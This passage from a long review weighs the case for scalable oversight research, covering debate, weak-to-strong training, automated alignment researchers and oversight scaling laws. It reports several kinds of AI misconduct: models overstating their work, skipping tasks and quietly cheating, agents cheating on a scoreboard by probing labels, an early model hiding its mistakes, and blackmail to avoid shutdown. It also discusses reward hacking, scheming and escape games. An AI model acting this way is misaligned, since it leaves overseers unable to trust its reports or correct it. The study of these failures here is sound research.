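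The capabilities objection is even harder to reconcile with the claim that labs ignore the research, because a method can't speed up frontier training if no lab uses it. The research could still do so indirectly, for example if researchers learn skills on oversight projects and later use them to build stronger models. But with only about 30 to 90 people in the field, that effect is probably small. The objection therefore applies mainly to research that labs adopt.

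### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far safety research overlaps with capabilities research. By "safetywashing" they meant presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models' results. They then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. Where the correlation is strong, a lab can improve its safety results just by training a larger model.

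Ren and colleagues examined two datasets that researchers use in scalable oversight experiments. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. GPQA had a 77.7% correlation with capability, and QuALITY had 88.8%. The capability tests themselves averaged 67.5%, so by this measure the two datasets are ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving general capability.

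They also described an argument that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work, because every developer of very advanced AI will eventually need better feedback than people can give. Another was that other tools, such as lie detectors for AI systems, could replace it. But they listed both among "dubious intuitive arguments", alongside arguments for the research, and wanted measurements to settle the matter.

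The correlations don't support the conclusion about methods. Ren and colleagues measured how many questions a model answers correctly by itself. A debate experiment uses GPQA only as a source of questions, and measures how much better a weaker judge does after hearing the debate. Similarly, pupils' marks in a mathematics exam may closely track their general ability, but a school can still use the exam to test whether tutoring works by comparing pupils with and without a tutor. The criticism does apply to papers that present higher accuracy on such questions as progress on oversight.

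Even the judge's accuracy can mislead, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, showed with a deliberately useless protocol. A model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Current models usually choose the right answer to easy questions, so the judge scores well despite providing no oversight. They proposed measuring how much a protocol rewards honesty:

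agent score difference = log(judge's belief in the true answer when a model argues for it) − log(judge's belief in the false answer when a model argues for it)

If the judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is about 0.29. Under a useless protocol, where the judge fully believes both answers, the difference is zero however capable the model is. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics questions and one judge model, debate scored higher than every alternative, including a simplified version of RLHF. The trial told models to argue for false answers, and a model that deceives without being told to might behave differently.

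In a companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, Ren and colleagues argued more broadly that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that more capable models won't solve and leave the rest to capabilities researchers. A reader objected that newer models tend to be more capable and to have more safety training, so capability and safety could be correlated even if capability did nothing for safety. A co-author agreed that the correlations do not establish a cause and may not hold for later models, and described them as a starting point for setting priorities.

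Newer studies support the general warning but don't settle the question for scalable oversight. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Results on some kinds of safety test, including ethics and bias, tracked results on capability tests more closely than they tracked each other. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, or wrongly refuse harmless ones, were exceptions. Scalable oversight was not among the categories.

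*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark closer to oversight, R-Judge, in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and decide whether they were unsafe. Across 20 models, the headline score correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly passed correlated at only 0.16. A judge that called every record unsafe got a headline score of 0.69, higher than five real models. More knowledgeable models were better overseers by one measure but hardly better by the other, so a sceptic who wants to leave oversight to capabilities teams has to say which of these skills will improve by itself.

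## The reply of oversight researchers

Oversight researchers disagree about why their work matters. Some are preparing for models that nobody could supervise unaided. Others mainly want people to judge today's models more accurately, which would be worthwhile even if AI progress stopped. Immediate benefits are easier to demonstrate than future ones, but they also give labs a commercial reason to do the research themselves.

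### Supervision beyond human ability

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that nothing in current methods would stop AI systems at the level of human ability. Systems could surpass people just by doing ordinary human work much faster and on a much larger scale. They can also have intuitions that people lack. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has a far better intuitive grasp of proteins than any human.

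The researchers infer that supervision gets harder as the gap between a system and its overseer widens. They expect that human overseers alone won't be enough for sufficiently powerful systems, so they plan to have AI systems help people judge other AI systems. They want to start early because developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that could cause them, which the researchers call an evidence dilemma.

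DeepMind's plan covers systems that match or exceed the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later, so it doesn't depend on preparing for superintelligence now, which a sceptic might call impossible. DeepMind's researchers also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research that go into them. If they are right, researchers can test each method as models improve, and a method only has to work for the next few steps of that improvement.

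Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated the problem with Move 37, a Go move played by its AlphaGo program. The move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, and even experts did not see at first how good it was. A human rater would probably have marked it down. But Go is an odd example, because every game has a winner and a program can learn from wins and losses without anyone judging its moves. Jan Leike made this point about chess in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, noting that people can see who won without understanding the strategy. The lack of a human limit on AI ability therefore supports oversight research only for tasks without a clear result. Leike gave the example of setting economic policy, where people struggle to tell good work from bad.

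Pfau, of UK AISI's alignment team, argued that existing methods are inadequate "even ignoring deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. Labs have no good training objective for tasks without human labels. By default, he said, they train models on tasks that a program can check, use them on tasks that a program can't, and hope they do well. A model with no hidden aims could still fail under this approach, because it may have learned to do whatever passes the checks.

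Pfau doubts that testing alone can fix this, since no set of tests covers every case. Proving that a large model always behaves safely seems too hard. His team wants something in between, a proof that honesty is the best strategy once training has converged, combined with evidence that it has converged. Even then, a deceptive model could cause trouble that no single check would reveal. For example, a model advising on a long research project might give a reasonable answer every time and still steer the researchers away from one promising direction.

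### What Leike concedes to the sceptics

Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, accepts much of the sceptics' case in his defence of oversight research. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reported that simple changes to training had been very effective at making models behave better. To stop models from taking harmful actions as agents, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, Anthropic added some example answers, training prompts and data for the reward model. It had seen almost none of this behaviour in its tests since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

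But Leike called this alignment "on easy mode", because researchers could still read and understand what the models produced. They rely on that understanding to write training data, read transcripts and measure progress. Once models act in ways that people don't understand, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can see or fully trust. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in an interview recorded in December 2025. According to Wiblin, the interviewer, they discussed why success in aligning current models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

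Leike also reported that Anthropic had made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer, even though its scalable oversight research had concentrated on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic had labels didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. A supporter could conclude that the problem needs more work, while a sceptic could reply that a well-equipped team had already worked on it for much of a year and made little progress. Leike's guess, if correct, slightly favours the supporter, because the problem would lie in the choice of test tasks rather than in the methods.

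His strategy is to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it. The agent would then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, so people wouldn't have to supervise one directly. He argued that people could check the agent's work because alignment research is their own field. Some of that research can also be scored, for example with PGR for weak-to-strong supervision, so labs could automate it before they know how to oversee fuzzy tasks.

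Three months later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described using language models to do scalable oversight research. Leike (2026) wrote on X that Anthropic chose this topic because most alignment research takes judgement to evaluate, and progress on oversight would let automated researchers take on problems that people can supervise only weakly. If this works, oversight research would benefit other areas of alignment even if no lab uses debate to train a product, although a lab would still need good oversight to train the automated researchers.

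A reader of Leike's January essay doubted that checking would be so easy. Human researchers make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. All research also involves small judgements, such as which results to plot and which odd patterns to mention, so nobody could check only the fuzzy parts. If the reader is right, automated researchers will need better oversight from the start, even on projects that seem to have a clear score.

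### More accuracy per hour

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that the number of actions an AI system takes will matter more for scalable oversight than the problem people usually picture, actions that no human could ever understand. A person could judge any one action by investigating it for long enough, but the system takes far too many for that. If a lab spent its whole budget on a single change to a program, it could almost certainly find out whether the change hides a security flaw. It can't do this for every change, so it has to decide how much human time each one gets, which determines how subtle a flaw the reviewers can catch.

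On this view, overseers' competence is closely tied to how much time they spend, because a reviewer who can't judge a piece of work after ten minutes may be able to judge it competently after ten hours. A better method lets people reach the same accuracy in less time, or greater accuracy in the same time.

Suppose a lab needs judgements on 1,000 code changes written by a model. These numbers are invented for illustration:

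| Method of review | Time per change | Total hours | Error rate | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, unaided | 30 minutes | 500 | 20% | 200 |
| Thorough, unaided | 2 hours | 2,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Quick, with mediocre AI critiques | 30 minutes | 500 | 15% | 150 |
| Quick, with good AI critiques | 30 minutes | 500 | 10% | 100 |

Unaided reviewers would need 1,500 extra hours here to match the results of good critiques. Mediocre critiques still prevent 50 wrong judgements without taking any extra human time. If oversight is a matter of degree, rather than a problem that researchers either solve or don't, every improvement has some value, even mediocre critiques, and the research could be useful long before anyone knows how to supervise a superintelligence.

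Shlegeris thought researchers often neglect the trade-off between the quality and the number of labels. In 500 hours, the lab in the example could collect 1,000 quick judgements with 200 errors, or 250 thorough ones with 25 errors. The better choice depends on how many examples the model needs. If larger models learn from fewer examples, labs may come to prefer a small number of thorough labels. They could then use elaborate methods such as long debates, but unaided experts would also have time to work carefully, which would reduce the need for such methods.

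An oversight method that saves reviewers' time could still be impractical if it takes days to produce a judgment. An agent may have to wait for approval before it takes a risky action, and some kinds of training work worse when labels arrive late.

The quantitative view has limits, because a method that only saves time doesn't help when an action is too subtle to evaluate in any practical amount of time. Shlegeris accepted this but thought much of the risk comes from the first transformative systems, which may not be much smarter than people.

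More help also doesn't always make people more accurate. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) described a Google DeepMind study in which human raters checked facts in AI outputs. Evidence found by an AI helped the raters a lot, but when they also saw the AI's reasoning and confidence, they could trust the AI too much and become less accurate.

A bigger problem is reward hacking, which would change the error rates in the table during training. The model would learn to produce the kinds of flaws that raters miss, so raters would make more mistakes. A method that halves errors on a fixed set of answers could do much better or much worse than that in training, depending on how easily a model can exploit the remaining errors.

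### Flawed rewards make AI less useful

Another defence starts from what happens when a lab trains with a poor reward signal. After Zach Stein-Perlman relayed Shah's account of his debate research, another safety researcher asked what would go wrong without a better reward and considered several possibilities.

The researcher agreed that a bad reward makes a model more likely to develop dangerous goals that carry over to other situations, but didn't expect the effect to be overwhelming. A model might also cause a catastrophe directly by exploiting its reward, though earlier models would probably have exploited theirs in harmful but survivable ways, giving developers a warning. The remaining problem is that a model trained on a bad reward is less useful than it could have been. Labs train models to get useful work from them, and the researcher considered this loss of usefulness the most important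 reason to study scalable oversight.

Shah was less sure. He thought bad rewards might have a large effect on dangerous goals. He also saw a safety benefit in usefulness, because better training could make a smaller model equally competent, and he believed smaller models were less likely to plot against their developers.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, gave examples of the lost usefulness, mostly from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On hard tasks, the models exaggerated what they had achieved, skipped difficult parts and sometimes cheated without making it clear. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often left out substantial parts without saying so. When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually said that it hadn't.

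Greenblatt blamed poor grading in training, which rewarded the models for work that only looked good. He also had separate copies of the model review the work. These reviewers helped, but misleading write-ups sometimes fooled them, even when he had told them which kind of cheating to look for. When a model cheated, its work often looked better but accomplished less. This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt acknowledged that he uses models unusually, leaving them to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities.

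The loss of usefulness affects safety because bad rewards would slow safety research, which is often harder to check, more than the work that makes models more capable. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought the difference was modest but expected it to grow as labs fixed the faults that matter most to paying customers.

### Would labs do the work anyway?

If usefulness is the main benefit of better rewards, the sceptics who expect labs to develop scalable oversight for profit have a stronger case.

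Greenblatt agreed up to a point. For tasks like his own, he saw about a 70% chance that the bad behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he doubted that commercial incentives alone would fix the faults that are harder to measure. He thought similar behaviour very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can check the answer, and judging the work may be barely easier than doing it.

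This both supports and threatens oversight research. AI critiques and recursive reward modelling rely on work being easier to judge than to produce, and Leike claimed in his talk that this is also true of alignment research. If judging is not easier for the tasks Greenblatt has in mind, labs will leave a gap there, but these methods will have lost their advantage. The case for work outside the labs' commercial teams is therefore strongest for tasks of intermediate difficulty, where customers would miss the faults but an assisted reviewer could find them.

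After Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, safety researchers argued about one such case, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). This Google DeepMind method rewards each step a model takes according to whether an overseer expects it to be beneficial in the long run. The model gets no extra reward for later results, so it has no incentive to set up a trick over several steps, even one the overseer would have missed. One participant suspected that labs would find methods like this by themselves if the methods made models more capable, and would not use them otherwise.

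One of MONA's developers replied with a hypothetical coding model that learns to leave out error checks because its programs then run faster. The programs later fail in use, but the lab attributes the failures to the difficulty of anticipating everything and fixes each fault separately. If the lab had trained with MONA, it would have noticed that the new model's code caused fewer bugs. The method would have made a better product, but the lab has no reason to try it because nobody has connected the faults to a common cause. The participant found this at least plausible and later added a note that the original objection had been at least partly wrong.

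The example is invented, but it shows how a method could be commercially valuable and still go undeveloped. MONA's developer also expected that a lab first trying the method would get poor results, because nobody had worked out how to give good approval for each step. Debate is also hard to get right because it involves many small design decisions and expensive training runs with several models. Even so, the developer saw a more than 50% chance that debate would produce decent results in at least one domain by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar wrote that most of their amplified oversight team's effort was going into experiments with debate, which the team had not yet published. Outsiders therefore can't judge how much of this work is done.

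### Scheming research or oversight research?

Some defenders of oversight research go further and argue that it deserves a larger share of safety funding. A commenter on Greenblatt's post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* called the AI safety community "overinvested in scheming research relative to scalable oversight research". A model schemes when it strategically undermines its training, testing or other oversight. The commenter, an AI lab employee whom another participant called Sam, was probably Sam Marks, the only Sam whom Greenblatt thanked for comments on the post.

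The commenter argued that models had turned out better than many people feared. Some researchers had expected models this capable to scheme, pursue harmful goals across many situations or deliberately cover up their mistakes, but the commenter saw no good evidence that released models did any of these things. The faults Greenblatt described seemed to come from bad habits rather than strategy, and better oversight in training is a natural way to correct them. The commenter still thought scheming might appear in more capable models, but later than people had expected, perhaps after AI can do alignment research at a human level.

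The evidence had at least one exception, which was that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, taken steps to hide their mistakes. The commenter called this terrifying to read but doubted that the final version still did it.

Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment but drew a weaker conclusion. He thought that in 2024 he would have estimated the chance of scheming in a model like Mythos Preview at only about 2%, so he learned little from its apparent absence. He agreed that safety researchers had put too little effort into making AI better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. But he thought they had also neglected AI control, which is work on limiting the harm a scheming model could do. He had no firm view on whether too much effort had gone into work on scheming as a whole.

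He also estimated that roughly a third of the risk comes from models that scheme before AI has made human researchers obsolete, and two thirds comes later. By then people should ideally have handed safety research over to AI systems, which will go well only if those systems do good work even when it is hard to check. But he found this handover much harder to work on, and suggested putting about 1.5 times as much effort into early scheming as into the handover. If effort should be proportional to the size of a risk multiplied by how easily research can reduce it, then by his estimates early scheming is about three times as tractable as the handover.

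The commenter disputed that difference because researchers could try many things to improve the handover, such as building training environments for automated alignment researchers. Such work overlaps with ordinary capabilities research, which makes it less distinctively useful for safety and, the commenter added, more socially awkward for safety researchers. Another participant largely agreed and wanted scheming research to focus on measurement and monitoring, because there was not yet much to fix.

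Even if the commenter is right, oversight research could still be wasted in the sense used here, because scheming research may not be the best alternative. The comment also said that work on directly automating alignment research was underfunded, and that work might be a better use of the money than either.

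## Do results on small models carry over to frontier training?

Some results on small models carry over to frontier training and others don't, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which will. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a weak-to-strong method had worked well on small models but made no measurable difference to Claude Sonnet 4. In August it reported fixes for deception, sycophancy and other faults that still worked on models several times larger. In some experiments, debate has helped capable models and done nothing for weaker ones. The sceptics' first premise, that results on small models do not carry over, is therefore too broad, but the April experiment is a good example of the failure they describe.

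### A weak-to-strong method that failed on Claude Sonnet 4

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and the strong model had 4 billion. Both are tiny by frontier standards, which kept each training run under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

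Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine automated alignment researchers, copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared their findings on a forum. After five more days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

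The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see each score, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some also cheated by changing one answer and working out the correct label from whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, but even honest agents will get some lucky scores if they try enough variations.

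Wen and colleagues therefore tested the two best methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The top method scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still about double the best human-tuned result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for code. So a method could fail to carry over even between two tasks for the same pair of small models.

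The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training infrastructure. Anthropic's announcement says the agents' most effective method was tested, which would suggest that PGR fell from 0.97 to nothing. The more specific technical report identifies a different method, one of the top performers, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models.

That method tries to correct the supervisor's mistakes before the student learns from them. A program shows the untrained student each pair of replies, in several wordings and in both orders, and records how strongly the student favours one reply. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the supervisor is unsure or the student disagrees. The program uses Bayes' rule to combine the supervisor's and student's judgements into a probability for each label. The student trains on these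 revised labels, and the program uses the student's improved judgements to revise them again.

On Sonnet 4, the best version of this method raised the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues traced the problem to the first step. On Anthropic's production data, the base model had only a slight preference between the two replies, so the program had little information for correcting the labels. They suspected they had failed to draw out what the model knew, because they had only asked it to answer "A" or "B" with a single token, without letting it reason first.

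If they are right, a better version might work, and one unsuccessful trial of one method is little evidence about weak-to-strong supervision as a whole. But the explanation also gives sceptics some support, because the agents' method depended on a feature of one small model and one dataset, and nobody noticed until the feature was missing. Wen and colleagues concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit such features, and that an idea carries over only if the new setting has the same structure.

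### Fixes for ten measurable failures

In the August experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train the fault out of an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one GPU, and each search lasted up to 48 hours.

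According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks at once, and Chen and colleagues kept another hidden from them. For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved on the untrained model's score on the hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvements held.

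They got this result only because the agents had to improve on several benchmarks together. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Results on jailbreaks were similar. Whether a fix carries over seems to depend a lot on how researchers look for it, which is encouraging because they can control that.

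Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people had proposed ideas for. But the people never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

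Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to frontier training. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full production training, closed 72%.

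This result is impressive, but it is weak evidence that results from small models carry over, because Sonnet 5 searched directly on the large model. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches directly on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, so those are weak evidence too. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

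The 65% may also overstate how well the method works. In the main experiment, the agents worked on benchmarks, and the researchers ran a separate test with Petri, an automated tool that plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. With Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours optimising the Petri score directly, and the comparison with the released model uses that same score.

### Why measurable failures may transfer better

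A developer that can measure a fault can measure it again on a larger model and discard any fix that has stopped working. Anthropic could detect the failure of its weak-to-strong method on Sonnet 4 only because it already had the answers to the comparisons it used as a test. On a task that humans can't judge, the same failure could go unnoticed, and the lab would release a model that had learned its supervisor's mistakes.

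Most of the August fixes trained a model on its own better answers, which a program or fixed rule picked out. For example, a sycophantic model can usually give the honest answer when the user expresses no opinion, and training can teach it to give that answer under pressure. Larger models can do this too. The April method, by contrast, needed the student to have clear opinions before training and the supervisor to make mistakes in a predictable pattern. Both the clarity of the opinions and the pattern of mistakes may change when either model changes.

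The difference may also arise because the August methods were scaled up less. Even a model 4.7 times the size of a 7-billion-parameter one has only about 33 billion parameters. The April method went from a 4-billion-parameter model to Sonnet 4, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published, and to new data and infrastructure, in a single step. Nobody has tried the April method on a model 4.7 times larger, or used one of the small-model fixes from August in production training. Without those two tests, we can't say how much of the difference comes from the type of problem.

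Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This is a large omission because a lab might do a lot of such training afterwards, and a coding model that learns to pass tests by any means could also relearn to deceive. They also checked for side effects only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The methods still passed the check because the samples were too small to distinguish such drops from noise, but a lab selling the model would probably care about them.

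The preprint of the same work has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). In it, Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and they give scalable oversight as an example. Their success is therefore encouraging for fixing known faults in small models, but it doesn't show that the weak-to-strong method that failed in April would now work.

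### Most safety research does not need frontier models

A 2026 analysis examined how often AI safety research needs a frontier model. Its author collected 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025 and used a language model to score how much each one's main result depended on advanced AI. The model found enough evidence to score 477 of them.

| What the main result needed | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|
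| No AI model at all | 12.4% |
| Only models below the frontier | 52.0% |
| Models below the frontier, though stronger ones made the result better | 32.9% |
| A frontier model | 2.7% |

The labels are rough. The author checked ten by hand and agreed with the language model on five. The other five were off by one level, mostly because the language model gave more weight to small benefits from stronger models. None of the disagreements involved the top level, so this check is of little use for judging the accuracy of the 2.7%. A more informative test varied the language model's instructions on a sample of 100 papers. Even when the instructions favoured high scores, it put only 5% of the papers in the top level.

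The share was higher, at 7.3%, among the most cited quarter of papers. The data exclude unpublished work inside labs, where research that needs frontier models is most likely to happen. Researchers outside the labs have to choose projects they can do with the models available to them. The low figure partly reflects those choices, so we can't infer from it that frontier access would have been useless to them.

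More importantly, the analysis measured what researchers needed to obtain a result, and a result obtained on small models may not apply to large ones. Similarly, a drug that cures mice may fail in people. Wen and colleagues needed only a 4-billion-parameter student to show that their method could reach a PGR of 0.78. By the standards of the analysis, that finding did not depend on a frontier model, but it did not hold for Sonnet 4.

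A method can fail on a larger model even if it doesn't depend on any quirk of the small one. A lab's existing training may already have removed the mistakes that the method corrects, leaving little to gain. Production training can also run much longer than an experiment, giving the model more chances to find weaknesses in its judge. A method that looks stable after 100 steps might fail after 10,000.

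Good methods can also fail on small models. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. They thought such ideas might work on larger models. A researcher who can only afford small models will discard these ideas, so some methods that would have been useful to a frontier lab may go unpublished.

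The failure rate matters less to the value of oversight research if small experiments are cheap. Suppose only one method in 20 works on a frontier model, and finding each method costs $18,000. Finding 20 would cost $360,000, which is probably less than a lab spends on one researcher in a year. The lab would then have to try all 20 on a large model, which could cost far more. Researchers could reduce that cost by first testing each method on several sizes of model and keeping only those whose benefits don't shrink as the models get larger.

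### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Scalable oversight also has to keep working as the capability gap between the model and its overseer grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight gets harder. They had language models play four games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, Houdini. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for a deliberate flaw. In Wargames, it tries to prevent a fictional AI from escaping. In Debate, the Guard is the judge.

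Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))

Each model has separate scores for the two roles in each game, and a general score from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. If the two sides in a game have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning, while a Guard 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues measured how performance in each game changed with general ability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, Houdini gained more from extra ability than the Guard did.

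They used these trends to estimate what would happen if people relied on a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every link has to hold. Two links that each hold 90% of the time give an 81% chance of success, so adding links helps only if each becomes much safer. With the best number of links, and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

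| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is nearly the worst possible result for a judge who isn't being systematically misled, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right 50% of the time. Debate's score is much higher than those of the other games, but a random player almost never wins those games, so the table shouldn't persuade a lab to choose debate.

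The estimates fell further for larger gaps. If they are roughly right, a method that works when the gap between two models is small could fail when it is large, even if nothing else changes. But the games are simple, and Engels and colleagues told the models to behave badly. A model with its own reasons to deceive might act differently. They also calculated the figures from fitted lines rather than by running whole chains of oversight.

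Later work casts some doubt on whether the gap is the right thing to measure. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small Qwen models to solve school mathematics problems, with another model judging their answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smallest model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy held steady.

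Wang tested whether a judge's resistance to being fooled depended more on its own ability or on its lead over the model. If the lead mattered more, models should have taken longer to fool judges with larger leads, but in one comparison the judge with the larger lead was fooled 3.5 times sooner. Across 12 pairings, models fooled accurate judges less thoroughly, while the size of the lead had no clear effect. However, 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations formally, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the cases scalable oversight is meant for, where the judge is weaker than the model.

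Judges of nearly the same size also differed greatly. Wang measured the extra share of wrong answers that a judge came to accept during training. This share ranged from 37% to 85% among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers. A lab that predicted a judge's reliability from its size alone could be badly wrong.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reported that weak-to-strong training produced larger improvements when the supervisor and student were closer in size, and also when the student was larger. These trends conflict if AI models improve and human supervisors don't, because the student gets larger while the gap between student and supervisor widens. Experiments on models of up to 7 billion parameters can't show which effect will be stronger.

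### Debate with more capable models

Debate has had mixed results from the start. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier work. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) got better results when the debaters could read the text and the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that stronger AI debaters helped weaker AI judges in the same situation. But when Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges all the information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

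The early successes may therefore have come from debaters quoting passages that the judge hadn't seen. This is useful, but it differs from helping a judge assess an argument that is too difficult for it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) gives some support to the theory behind debate. Its models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, which fits the theory's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, they sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments for positions they didn't hold.

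The clearest sign that debate might improve with scale comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). One model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Elasky and colleagues compared this with letting the first model defend its answer unopposed. They reported the gain from debate in points of macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

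| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two differences were within the noise. Someone who tested only those pairs would have concluded that debate doesn't work. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

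Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two with the largest commercial models also used a different task. Still, Elasky and colleagues suggest that before training with debate, a lab could cheaply test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They also found that nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. If that holds in training, a lab could get most of the benefit by using a critic instead of a full debate.

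All these experiments used debate to judge answers from models that were not trained on the verdicts, so they could not show whether debate prevents reward hacking. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the published test closest to frontier practice. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

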